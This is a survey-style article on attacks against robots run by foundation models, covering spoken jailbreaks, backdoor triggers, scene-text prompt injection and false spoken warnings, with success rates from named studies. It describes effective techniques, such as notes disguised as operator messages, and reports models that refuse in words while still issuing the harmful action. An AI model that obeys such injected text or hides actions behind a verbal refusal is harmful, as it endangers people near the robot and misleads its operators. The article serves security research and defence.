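# Which Input Channels an Attacker Controls in Deployed Robots and Embodied Agents

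## How an embodied agent takes in information and who can write to it

An embodied agent is a system in which a learned model helps decide the physical actions of a robot, vehicle or drone. Most current ones rely on foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train on broad collections of text, images or video and then adapt to particular jobs. Large language models work on text, vision-language models work on text and images, and vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn images and an instruction into robot actions.

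The first industrial robots repeated programmed movements in closed-off spaces, and a second generation planned its movements from explicit mathematical models of the body and its surroundings (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Both took in structured goals and sensor streams through fixed interfaces. A robot run by a foundation model may also take in free-form speech, text on a wall, web documents, its own stored history and messages from other robots. An attacker may therefore not need to break into a motor controller, because altering information the model relies on can be enough (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*).

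An input channel is any route by which information reaches the agent and can change what it does. Write access is the ability to place or alter content on a channel. Who has write access depends heavily on where the robot works and which interfaces its maker built, so the same model can face different attackers in a locked warehouse than in a family kitchen.

### One turn of the control cycle

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use a household chore as their running example: a robot has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a specified place. Liu and colleagues give a general formula for the cycle that such a robot runs through:

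(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

The three inputs on the left are the user's task u (here, the request about the cup), the stored context mₜ and the raw sensor readings oₜ. The stored context includes conversation history, long-term memory and any documents the system has retrieved. The subscript t counts turns of the cycle.

From these inputs the system forms a structured state, sₜ, such as "the cup is on the counter and the gripper is empty". Internal reasoning, hₜ, then produces a plan, pₜ, such as driving to the counter, grasping the cup and carrying it to the sink. The next step of the plan becomes an executable action, aₜ. The motors carry it out, which changes the robot's own condition (r) and its physical surroundings (x). The sensors then take a new reading, which starts the next turn. The task normally stays fixed over many turns, while the readings change every turn.

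Gong and colleagues divide the same cycle into modules and include parts the formula leaves out. A control module sits between the chosen action and the motors and computes movements the body can perform from its current position. Middleware, such as the widely used ROS 2, carries messages between the components. Cloud services, memory stores, telemetry and software suppliers are outside the robot. In a real machine, many of the arrows in the formula are therefore messages that software delivers. Anyone who can write to that software can change the state, the plan or the action without going through a camera or microphone.

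Gao and colleagues distinguish two slower processes that run alongside the cycle. Training uses recorded experience to change the model's parameters, while memory stores records or skills for later use without changing the parameters. A false entry in memory can therefore affect the agent's later tasks even though the model is the same one the maker shipped.

The cup example also shows that a visible failure reveals little about its cause. Gao and colleagues list several ordinary reasons the gripper might close and leave the cup on the counter: the position estimate was out of date, the grip did not suit the cup, or the movement came too late. An attacker could cause the same failure by corrupting the camera image, the stored position or the timing of messages.

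### Planners, VLAs and two-level designs

Real systems differ in how many of these steps exist in a form that a person or a checking program can read.

In a planner-and-skills system, a language model chooses among predefined robot skills that conventional controllers carry out. Boston Dynamics built one from Spot, its four-legged robot, and a Gemini Robotics model from Google, and describes it in *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*. The developers told the model that it had access to a mobile robot with cameras and an arm, and gave it a finite set of tools. Each tool is a short script that runs some logic of its own and translates the model's request into a call to Spot's programming interface. The tools let the model move the robot between locations, take pictures, and identify, grasp and put down objects. In the cup example, such a planner would issue a series of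 calls, and software could log or block each one before the robot moved.

Liu and colleagues describe this point, before the robot acts on the plan, as a natural security checkpoint. But if the robot's software runs whatever the planner produces without checking it, a bad instruction, a false state and a misread image can all affect the skills through the plan.

A VLA removes most of these stopping points. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) defines a VLA as a policy π that takes the robot's joint state, the camera image and the instruction, and returns the next 50 actions.

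π(joint state, image, instruction) → 50 actions

An action chunk is a short sequence of actions that the model predicts at once and the robot executes before the model decides again. If a chunk held fifty actions and the robot performed fifty a second, the robot would move for a full second based on one look at the scene, even if the chunk was bad. Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) output action tokens, which are discrete symbols that software decodes into movement commands such as a small shift of the gripper. Others output continuous values directly.

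An end-to-end VLA may turn an image into movement without stating the cup's position or listing any steps. Liu and colleagues point out that such a model may never expose its state, reasoning or plan. Some VLAs do write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer can read it, but this gives weaker control than a plan that a separate program has to accept before anything moves. VLAs are current products as well as a research design. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest VLA on 10 November 2026 as the company's most capable so far.

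The two-level design, which the company Figure uses for its humanoid robots, pairs a slow reasoning model with a fast controller. Figure's *Helix* calls the slow model System 2 and the fast one System 1. System 2 produces latent representations, which are arrays of numbers inside the network, and System 1 turns them into continuous actions 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third layer, System 0, which handles balance and contact and turns System 1's targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second.

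Each layer receives a different set of inputs. System 2 handles language and interprets the scene. System 1 receives data from the head cameras, palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors, along with the position of every joint and latent goals from System 2. System 0 receives joint state and the motion of the robot's base, but no images or language. Camera content therefore reaches System 1 directly, and a safeguard that examined only System 2's inputs would not cover that path.

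| Design | Example | What a reviewer could read between input and movement | What stays inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-and-skills | Spot with Gemini Robotics | Each tool call, its arguments and its result | Why the planner chose that call |
| Single VLA | The policy in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* | The actions, and written reasoning in models that produce it | Usually the state estimate and the plan |
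| Two-level with latent goals | Helix 02 | Joint targets from System 1 and motor commands from System 0 | The goal that System 2 passes down |

The form of the link between levels matters more here than the number of levels. Google also sells developers a slow planner that can sit above a fast model, but the link is a function call. Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in April as a model that can call VLAs or user-defined functions, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a July successor that commands both action models and robot interfaces. An operator of such a hybrid can read that the planner asked for "pick up the cup", but what happens inside the VLA that receives the request is as opaque as before.

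### Inputs in three current systems

Makers' documents give a fair picture of which channels exist, and a much poorer one of who may use them.

**Spot with a Gemini planner** has two written channels with different owners. The user makes requests in natural language, and the developers write the text that defines the tools. The cameras are a third channel. According to Google DeepMind, ER 1.6 can read gauges and sight glasses, a use the company found through work with Boston Dynamics. eWeek's *Google, Boston Dynamics Teach Robot Dog ‘Spot’ to See, Think, and Act* (2026) reports that the model has been integrated into Spot for work in places such as factories. A dial on a pipe is then an input channel, and anyone who can reach the dial can write to it. ER 2 connects through Google's Gemini Live API over a two-way streaming link, which adds a network connection and a cloud account.

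**1X NEO.** NEO is a home humanoid that customers can reserve with a $200 deposit, with US deliveries starting in 2026. It has an unusually wide range of input channels. 1X's *NEO* lists a voice interface that gives access to every feature without a separate device, a phone app for managing chores and monitoring the robot, and remote piloting "from anywhere in the world" through the app and a virtual-reality headset. The hardware includes two fisheye cameras, four microphones, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, and the software stores information about the household to personalise the robot's behaviour. For chores that NEO cannot yet do, owners can schedule a 1X Expert, a company employee who guides the robot remotely. 1X's *NEO Home Robot Order Today* says these sessions help NEO learn, so an Expert's input may affect the robot's behaviour after the session ends, depending on how 1X uses it in training.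 The Robot Report, a trade publication, says 1X promised software updates, zones of the home that the robot will not enter, and blurring of people's faces.

The interface list and specifications on 1X's page do not cover whether NEO distinguishes an owner's voice from a guest's, what a remote Expert may override, or which of the routes can change a forbidden zone. NEO may well have controls on all of these, but a security assessment would have to begin by finding out.

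**Figure's humanoids.** The Helix 02 announcement specifies sensors and update rates, but not who may give the robot instructions, what network links it keeps open or what it logs. Figure's *Project Go-Big* shows that Helix responds to conversational commands such as "Walk to the kitchen table", which confirms a language channel but not who may use it. Evidence on deployment is also thin. The investment research firm Sacra reports in *Figure AI* that 40 Figure 03 robots are at a car plant, while the Helix 02 announcement presents demonstrations.

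Figure has since released Helix 2.5. The Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that Helix 02 started from an existing vision-language model, whereas Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 from random weights on Index, its own collection of human behaviour data. Helix 2.5 therefore doesn't depend on an existing model, but it depends more on the people and devices that supply data to Index. Figure says Index gains about 35 minutes of new recordings every second.

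### Write access, knowledge, authority and opportunity

Descriptions of attacks often treat four separate conditions as one. A guest in a home with a NEO robot has write access because they can speak near its microphones and put objects in front of its cameras, and they need no understanding of the robot to do so. A researcher who has downloaded a model's parameters may know in detail how it behaves but have no way to put words or pictures in front of a working robot.

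White-box access means full knowledge of a model's internals, grey-box access means partial knowledge, and black-box access means none, so the attacker sees at most the outputs. Published papers use these terms more loosely. Liu and colleagues include write access in their categories. They define a black-box adversary partly by actions, such as supplying language or moving objects, and add a "system-level" adversary who can reach middleware messages, network links and credentials. Gong and colleagues stay closer to knowledge, coding how much of the target component the attacker can see, with a level for none at all. Under either scheme, calling an attack black-box does not establish how its input would reach the robot. Attackers can also get knowledge from public sources. Google has published the code for its demonstration of ER 2 with Spot, so anyone can study how that example passes requests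 to the robot.

A channel's authority is what the system lets its content change, which may be the goal, the plan, a safety limit, or nothing. Liu and colleagues treat authority as a question of permission. A robot may understand a sentence on a wall, and the sentence may be harmless, but it should not replace the task the user set. A planner-and-skills system can enforce part of this in ordinary code, since a request cannot add a tool that the developers left out. Enforcement is harder in a VLA. Gao and colleagues explain that images and instructions enter a shared model, and nothing in the basic formula marks one as a command and the other as evidence about the room. Any such distinction has to come from training or from checks outside the model.

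Opportunity covers distance, time and the number of attempts. A printed pattern has to work from the angle and in the light in which the robot sees it, and keep working as the robot moves. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts to find an effective phrase can make them on a robot at home, but can hardly do so while walking past one in a shop. Attackers who know the model well can rehearse elsewhere and then need only one attempt on the robot. Those who know little can make up for it with many attempts.

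### Where the attacker stands

An attacker's position is their place relative to the deployment before any break-in. It largely determines which channels they can write to and when, but has very little bearing on what they know. Six positions cover the channels in the systems described above.

| Position | Who this is | Channels within reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Someone whose requests the system accepts as tasks | Instructions, and memory that builds up from conversation | The authority the maker gives to users |
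| Bystander | Someone near the robot with no right to set tasks | Objects, text and sounds around it | Must be in view, in earshot or within touch |
| Person in radio range | Someone close enough to exchange wireless signals, without an account | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and other radio links | Pairing, passwords and range |
| Remote account holder | Anyone with a working login, including staff, remote pilots and people with stolen credentials | App commands, schedules, remote control, cloud settings | The permissions of that account |
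| Supplier | A provider of training data, model parameters, software or parts | Whatever it ships, including updates | Has to act in advance, often without seeing the site |
| Connected party | Someone who controls another robot, a document or an online service from which the agent reads | Messages, retrieved text, results from tools | Depends on what the agent fetches, and when |

One person can hold several positions. A house guest with the Wi-Fi password is both a bystander and a person in radio range, and becomes a remote account holder if the owner shares the app. Users and bystanders are the hardest to tell apart from public documents. NEO's voice interface gives access to every feature, so a visitor is a user if the robot accepts any voice, but a bystander whose speech it should not treat as commands if it accepts only the owner's. In a factory, the distinction may depend on a person's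 job. A technician might be entitled to send Spot on an inspection round, while a cleaner only works beside the gauges it reads.

### Entry point and technique

The entry point is the first part of the system that the attacker directly corrupts. For each attack, Liu and colleagues record the first boundary the attacker crosses, the technique, the path along which the damage spreads, and the final effect. By their rule, a malicious request that leads to a dangerous plan enters through the instruction channel, even though the harm becomes visible in the planner. A defender who labels every such case a planning failure will keep repairing the planner and leave the instruction channel open.

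A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model before deployment, by corrupting the training data or the model itself, and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can arrive through different channels, so knowing that an attack is a backdoor is not enough to tell which channel carries its trigger. In some versions of BALD, an attack on language-model planners that Liu and colleagues discuss, the trigger is a word. *FlowHijack* (2026) gives two examples of visible triggers, a potted plant in the background and a person in a plaid shirt. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the set of joint angles at which a six-jointed arm begins its task.

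The channel that carries the trigger determines what has to happen on site. *FlowHijack* argues for visual triggers partly on the ground that an attacker could not easily slip a trigger word into someone else's prompt unnoticed. A bystander can bring in a visual trigger, such as a plant. If the trigger is something common, such as a type of shirt, a visitor can set off the behaviour unknowingly, so the supplier's position alone is enough for the attack.

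A robot arm might reach a backdoor's trigger pose in normal use, or because somebody left it there. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, however, fed the policy an altered joint reading at every step, whatever the arm's true position. To reproduce that on a working robot, an attacker would need to write to the state messages inside its software, which requires far more access than moving the arm. The channel that carries the trigger also determines which checks could detect it. *StepTrigger* (2026) hides its trigger in a walking robot's foot-contact signals, where a prompt filter or camera monitor may miss it.

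## Spoken and typed instructions

A robot's maker deliberately provides a channel for instructions and decides who can use it. The most restricted robots accept tasks only from an operator who has logged in or who types on a separate console. Others accept tasks from anyone with the robot's phone app. The least restricted have a microphone that picks up whatever people say nearby. Speech recognition turns this into text, which goes to the model alongside the owner's requests.

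A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it would refuse if asked plainly. Whether a jailbreak on a robot is an outsider's attack depends on whether the person giving the instruction is entitled to use that channel. If the owner of a robot dog words a request so that the dog runs into somebody, the owner is entitled to use the channel, but the maker's limit on what users may ask for has failed. If a passer-by does the same through an open microphone, that limit has failed and the robot has also taken a task from someone with no right to set one. A login would stop the passer-by but not the owner. Liu and colleagues make this distinction when they classify attacks by whether information comes from an authenticated user or from somewhere else. The distinction is easy to miss in experiments because the researchers are the robot's users.

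### RoboPAIR and its three access settings

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreaking method, on three systems. It builds on PAIR, a method for chatbots in which one language model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model scores the answer so the first model can try again. Against robots, PAIR often produced stories, or calls to functions the robot did not have. RoboPAIR gives the attacking model a description of the robot's programming interface and adds a checker that scores whether the robot could run the resulting code. Each search ran for at most ten rounds.

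The researchers wrote seven harmful tasks for a driving model and seven more for two robots, such as blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone or colliding with a person. They tried each task five times with each method, so each cell below covers 35 attempts.

| System | Attacker's knowledge | Instruction route | Direct request | Second request with less detail | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
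| Dolphins, NVIDIA's driving model | White-box | Text with a short video | 5 | 35 | 9 | 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | Grey-box | Typed text | 1 | 32 | 5 | 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot | Black-box | Speech through a phone app | 3 | 34 | 17 | 35 |

After the two robots refused, the researchers asked again without using the automated search, leaving out the incriminating details, and the robots complied in 66 of 70 attempts. Robey and colleagues ask whether a tool like RoboPAIR is needed, and suggest that many robots in use have no real resistance to thinly disguised requests. Part of the difficulty is that the wording of a command doesn't determine by itself whether the command is harmful. For example, a command to walk forward is harmless in an empty room but harmful when someone is standing in the way.

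Success also meant different things in the three settings. Dolphins only had to write a dangerous driving plan, and no car moved. In one Jackal example, the harmful act was an answer naming a place where an explosive would hurt people. For the Go2, the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the robot physically did what they had asked.

The Go2 is the black-box case because the researchers could reach its model only by voice. They got the robot to disclose its system prompt, the maker's standing description of its role and functions. They then ran the search offline, using OpenAI's models with that prompt, and read the finished wording into Unitree's app, so few of the failed attempts reached the robot. Anyone repeating this would need the app as well as the robot, which makes it closer to misuse by a user than to an attack by a passerby. Robey and colleagues say that their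 attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 require physical access.

Through speech, the researchers could also switch off the Go2's obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into whatever was in its path. *Skynet Starter Kit*, the abstract of a talk for the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, describes a more serious attack on a Unitree humanoid, in which a single spoken or typed sentence jailbreaks the on-board agent and leads to root privileges. These give the highest level of control over the operating system, so the attacker no longer has to persuade the model to act.

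### Refusing in words while issuing the action

Unlike a chatbot, a robot may refuse an instruction in words and still carry it out. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported this problem a few months before RoboPAIR appeared. Many planner-and-skills systems prompt the model for structured output, with one field for what the robot says and another for what it does. In one exchange printed in the paper, GPT-3.5-turbo apologised and declined in the first field but still included the movement command in the second. The control software acts on the second field, so a monitor that looked for refusals in the spoken reply would have classified this response as safe.

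Zhang and colleagues wrote 277 harmful requests and gave them to five models, directly and with three methods of manipulation. One method gives the model a role to play, another exploits the gap between the model's words and its actions, and a third, which they call conceptual deception, describes the steps of a harmful act without naming the harm. With GPT-4-turbo, direct requests produced the harmful action 25% of the time, and the three methods did so 83%, 66% and 65% of the time. GPT-4o responded similarly to direct requests, but the three methods worked less often, between 45% and 54% of the time. Jailbreaks collected for chatbots produced harmful actions less often than direct requests did, because the model tended to drop its role as a robot and answer only in words.

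The team also built a voice-controlled system with two real robot arms and GPT-4-turbo. Their methods got the system to carry out the harmful command in 68.57% of trials on average, compared with 22.85% for direct requests.

The paper assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model and can only speak to it as an ordinary user would. An owner fits that description, as does a guest if the robot accepts voice commands from anyone. The paper's ethics statement describes narrower conditions: physical access, carefully prepared wording, no basic safety monitoring, and dangerous objects already within the robot's reach.

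Zhang and colleagues tested a module that compares what the robot says with what it is about to do. On LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, the module reduced the success rate of attacks on the gap between words and actions from 36% to 21%. It barely affected conceptual deception, which fell from 60% to 58%. This is as expected, because in those cases the robot agrees to the request and then carries it out, so there is no mismatch to detect.

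### What the 2026 tests add

The models in both papers are long out of date. *RoboJailBench* (2026) reran RoboPAIR and the three BadRobot methods against Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), RoboPAIR succeeded 81.11% of the time on the benchmark's own instructions. RoboGuard, a published defence, reduced that to 31.11%, but conceptual deception still succeeded against it 94.44% of the time.

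A purpose-built model from 2026 still accepted most of these requests. The drop from 100% to 81% does not measure progress, because the tasks and the scoring differ. *RoboJailBench* has the model answer only "okay" or "deny", so its figures count acceptance and cannot detect a model that declines a request but acts on it anyway. The figures also predate Google's July release of ER 2.

A demonstration at the security conference Black Hat USA 2026 did include the newer model, and it delivered the attack through the robot's own microphone instead of the app. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that a team called BT6 used a Unitree Go2 with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. The team gave the robot input only through its standard camera and microphone, without breaking into the controller, stealing credentials or changing the firmware. Phrases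 spoken nearby became part of the model's context, and the robot then chose more aggressive behaviour. Written commands in front of the camera also changed the robot's behaviour.

A bystander would have the write access needed to do this. But the presenters knew far more than a bystander would, because they had analysed the Go2's firmware and found a skill named for attacking people and a command that disables obstacle avoidance. Antipov gives no success rates and does not say who connected the Gemini models to the robot. The Go2 in the 2024 tests identified its model as GPT-3.5, so BT6 may well have connected Gemini itself. If so, the result applies more directly to robots that developers connect to a model themselves than to the Go2 as Unitree sells it.

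BT6 describes how something a robot heard earlier can lead it to ignore, delay or reinterpret its operator's later commands. An operator who notices something wrong might then be unable to correct the robot with further commands, and would need a way to stop it that bypasses the language model.

### Warnings that make a robot stop

An attacker may also want to make the robot stop. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies short spoken warnings that lead a robot to abandon its work. The phrases are ordinary safety language that a robot should take seriously, so the attacker does not need to overcome a refusal or know anything about the model. The attacker could play the warnings through a hidden speaker, a phone or a public address system. An attacker who had compromised a cloud speech-recognition service could insert the same words for many robots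 at once.

The experiment simulated a household robot's decisions without using a physical robot. For each decision, a model received a generated picture of a room, a transcript of the microphone audio, the conversation so far and the current task, then chose one of 25 functions. Steinberg and Gal tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. When the prompt told the models to trust sound, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 67.6% of trials on average. Across all 15 phrases and every defensive prompt, stop rates ranged from 2.2% to 14.0%, depending on the model and how the system routed speech.

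Three different warnings stopped the robot more often than one warning repeated three times (79% to 98% of trials, depending on the model, versus 29% to 80%). Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent confirmation of an emergency. Safety engineers want that behaviour when the sources are independent, but the model cannot tell from a transcript that all three warnings came from one loudspeaker.

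Instructing the models to distrust all sound cut the average rate of full stops to 11.7%. It also left every model responding to genuine hazards less than 7% of the time, which makes the instruction a poor defense in a home or a warehouse. Qwen3-VL still lost time in 88% of attacked trials by acknowledging the warning instead of taking the next step of its task. Some of that was the model's habit under this prompt, since its total disruption rate of 98% was only 31.5 percentage points higher than with no attack.

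How much this adds to an attacker's options depends on the attacker's position. Someone beside a single robot could already block its path or unplug it, and Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that their attack requires the same kind of access. An attacker gains more from a concealed speaker, which is harder to notice, or from a compromised speech service, which could reach a whole fleet.

### From an accepted request to a movement

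A robot that agrees to a harmful request may still be unable to carry it out. POEX, a 2024 jailbreak method by Lu and colleagues, is named for "policy-executable" jailbreaks, whose output the robot can run. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, they found that many jailbreaks yield plans that look harmful but call functions that do not exist, contain logical errors, or require movements the robot's body cannot make. POEX includes an evaluator that checks for these problems. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) notes that methods such as POEX and RoboPAIR require a lot of computing and considerable access to the target model.

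A household robot that accepts a request to throw a cup at someone may still be unable to do it. Its developers may not have given it a throwing skill for the planner to call, the cup may be on a shelf the arm cannot reach, or the person may have moved since the camera last detected them. If the controller enforces a minimum distance from people, it will halt the arm whatever the plan contains.

Most of these obstacles are incidental to a particular robot and room. Gao and colleagues note that one arm may be unable to make a motion that another can, and a software update that adds a skill can remove an obstacle that nobody had thought of as a safeguard. The collision limit, however, was designed to prevent harm and can be tested.

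These obstacles are sometimes small. The three BadRobot methods averaged about 71% with GPT-4-turbo in the digital tests and 69% on the real arms, where the necessary objects were within reach. On the Go2, all seven harmful tasks could be built from movements and sensing functions the robot already had. End-to-end VLAs have no list of skills to limit an attacker, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) cites text attacks that could reach the full range of actions of commonly used VLAs.

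### Checking the speaker and limiting the skills

Prompting the model to check who is talking does little to protect a robot with an open microphone. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, a prompt to act only on registered voices reduced stops from 67.6% to 57.8%, because the model receives a transcript and has no voice to compare. The system therefore has to check the speaker before it converts speech to text.

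One set-up imitates such a check by labelling the operator "verified" and the attacker "unknown". With these labels, InternVL3.5's rate of stops fell from 11.8% to 4.9%, but GPT-5-Nano's hardly changed, and the rates for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL rose by about two percentage points. A label that the model can disregard is therefore a weak control. Ordinary software could use the same information to discard a stranger's request before it reaches the model.

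Rates were lowest, at 2.2% to 3.9%, when the operator had a separate text channel. The reason is unclear because the paper describes this set-up inconsistently. Its list of set-ups places the attacker's words in the audio transcript, but its discussion places them in the operator's text message. Only the first version would test whether separating the two channels helps.

Strict speaker checks have a serious drawback, since a robot that listens only to its owner will also ignore a visitor who shouts that a child is in the way. A maker could let anybody stop the robot but let only recognised speakers set tasks. That would block a passer-by's jailbreak, but false warnings could still stop the robot, so the operator would have to accept some needless stops. Steinberg and Gal recommend voiceprint checks, along with hardware interlocks or a separate safety classifier so that stopping does not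 depend on the language model, but they tested none of these. Every carer, relative and temporary worker would have to enrol a voiceprint, and the system would have to reject recordings of the owner and still would not prevent the owner from misusing the robot.

Limits on a robot's skills apply to owners and strangers alike. They make the robot less capable, and even a short list of skills may still allow harm. For example, two of the tools that Boston Dynamics gave Spot's planner, GoTo and TakePicture, cover most of what covert surveillance requires, one of the tasks in the RoboPAIR tests.

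Limits therefore have to account for the situation as well as the name of the skill. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes ROSClaw, a system that checks each proposed action against a configurable safety envelope before the robot moves. Its developers found that some models proposed actions outside the permitted range up to 4.8 times as often as others, so an operator who switches models may greatly increase the number of actions the checker has to block. Robey and colleagues call for filters of this kind, which would impose hard physical limits and take the robot's surroundings into account. They add that most robot companies reach proprietary models through an interface and may lack the infrastructure to retrain them, so checks outside the model are the part they can control.

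Such a filter relies on the robot's sensors to locate people. It also needs settings that spoken or typed instructions cannot change. In 2024, for example, a spoken request could turn off the Go2's obstacle avoidance.

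## Signs, labels and screens in the robot's view

A robot that can read takes in language through its cameras as well as its microphones. In scene-based prompt injection, the robot correctly reads text in its surroundings but wrongly treats it as a command, so words that should only inform it about the room change what it is trying to do. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from adversarial patches and other attacks that distort the image, because the remedies differ. Improving the robot's vision does not prevent a mistake that it makes after reading the text correctly.

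A bystander can put text in the robot's view with a pen and paper. A visitor could leave a note on a kitchen counter where NEO works, or tape a notice beside a gauge that Spot inspects. The visitor doesn't need to touch the robot, join its network or have an account, and can be gone before the robot arrives.

### Signs written to redirect a robot

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested printed and digitally inserted signs against four systems. The first chose a rooftop for a drone's emergency landing, the second (CloudTrack) identified a particular car from the air, the third (DriveLM) decided how a car should drive, and the fourth was a real robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path. Each ran with GPT-4o and, separately, with InternVL, an open model. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model produced the attacker's chosen answer. For the first three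 systems, the researchers tested the signs on images they had not used to design them.

| System | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| CloudTrack | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| DriveLM | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Real vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

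InternVL produced the attacker's preferred driving decision a third of the time even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. The real-vehicle figures appear to count commands the model produced from the vehicle's camera photographs, not actual collisions. In one of these cases, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a crash, followed by a command to proceed that cited the sign.

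The attacker in these tests knew more than a typical bystander. Burbano and colleagues call the setting black-box, but the attacker knew the model's system prompt and could query the model beforehand. Anyone can put up a sign, but making an effective one may take a lot of testing. On the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in a plain style worked 25.5% of the time, and adjusting their appearance as well raised that to 72.8%.

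Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, 2026) used ordinary paper notes with no automated search for better wording. Their study appears to be a later version of *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, which Liu and colleagues record as a test on a real robot. Samarakoon and colleagues used a real workspace with a robot arm, plastic fruit and three coloured baskets, but the arm didn't move. Each model received a photograph and a sorting command and returned a plan.

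Across 20 notes, the attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never caused the targeted kind of wrong placement. Notes that resembled ordinary labels for a basket or drop-off area never worked either. Notes made to look like messages from an operator, the system or a safety authority worked best, succeeding in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

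More detailed commands made one attack more successful. When the operator only asked for a fruit to go in the blue basket, notes that proposed a different sorting rule always failed. When the command spelled out the full sorting rule, the same notes succeeded 38% of the time with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that the notes succeeded because the command contained a rule they could replace.

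They also split each model's overall rate into two parts:

P(attack succeeds) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, given that it mentions the note)

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767, or about 27%. Gemini mentioned the notes more often (52.1%) but complied less often when it did (56.4%), which gives about 29%. Qwen was lower on both, at 24.2% and 20.7%. The mention rate is a rough measure of attention because the response format put the reasoning after the choice of basket, so a model could have processed a note without acting on it or mentioning it in the explanation.

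### Signs that ask for harm

In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied "indirect environmental jailbreaks", in which an attacker uses text in the scene to request something the robot should refuse, such as injuring someone or smashing an object. They tested 3,957 harmful instructions in simulated homes. The attacker could not speak or type to the robot and knew nothing about its model, but could write on surfaces, project text onto them, or persuade a member of staff to put up a notice. The attack software refined the wording beforehand on a substitute model.

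Success rates were 75% for Qwen3-VL, 59% for GPT-4o, 56% for Gemini 2.0, 32% for DeepSeek-VL2, 30% for GLM-4.5 and 21% for Claude 3.5. In the placement test, the rate was about 75% whether the text was on a wall, a table, the floor or the camera lens. Harmful requests that the researchers had not reworded succeeded about twice as often as text in the scene (57%) than as direct prompts (29%).

Qwen3-VL was the most vulnerable model here but the most resistant in the sorting test. The wording differs between the tests, and the model versions may too, but another likely reason is that only the sorting test required the sign to override an explicit command. Li and colleagues define a jailbreak as a case where the robot has no user instruction. An idle robot may therefore be easier to redirect than a busy one, and a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

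Text can also mislead a robot about where it is. Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, placed objects such as whiteboards in three-dimensional scenes and asked models to describe what they saw. In one example, a whiteboard led the model to describe a suburban street as a library. The attack assumes that the attacker can photograph the site, and it uses another model to choose where to put the object. In real offices, homes and streets, it succeeded in 55.8% of frames with GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tests covered only the models' descriptions, not robot actions, but they are relevant to robots whose planners rely on such descriptions, for example to decide whether the way ahead is flat or a staircase.

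Nearly all the models in these four studies are well behind those now on sale. In the BT6 demonstration, written commands also worked on newer Gemini models, which suggests that the problem persists, but the demonstration included no success rates.

### Planners that read and VLAs that move

A sign can act as a command only if its words reach a component that interprets language. A planner that receives only a list of objects and positions cannot read a poster. The multi-robot planner in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) has no text recognition, so the researchers added the attacker's words directly to its list of observations. Their experiment tests how the planner responds to the words, but not whether a camera would have delivered them. Other robots can take in text through a camera, either because the planner is a vision-language model or because separate software reads the text and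 passes it on. *RIPA* (2026) attacks the second route, among others, on a robot running ROS 2.

Some robots use text only to recognise objects. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) examines household robots that rely on CLIP, a model that matches images with words. A label stuck on an object can make CLIP identify the object as whatever the label names. The robot then fetches the wrong thing while following its owner's instruction. The label contains no command, so a rule against taking commands from signs would not prevent the error.

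*VLA-RISK*, a benchmark that tested three VLAs, argues that text attacks on vision-language models do not carry over directly to VLAs, because VLAs output a sequence of actions rather than text. It warns, however, that VLAs may still mistake labels or advertisements for instructions. The researchers therefore designed overlays for VLAs, with false object names, verbs that contradicted the task, and wrong directions. About 2,200 of the benchmark's 3,784 episodes use these overlays, and the models performed worse across all the tasks. The benchmark's headline success rate of 63.99% is for a different attack, which used instructions that were impossible to carry out.

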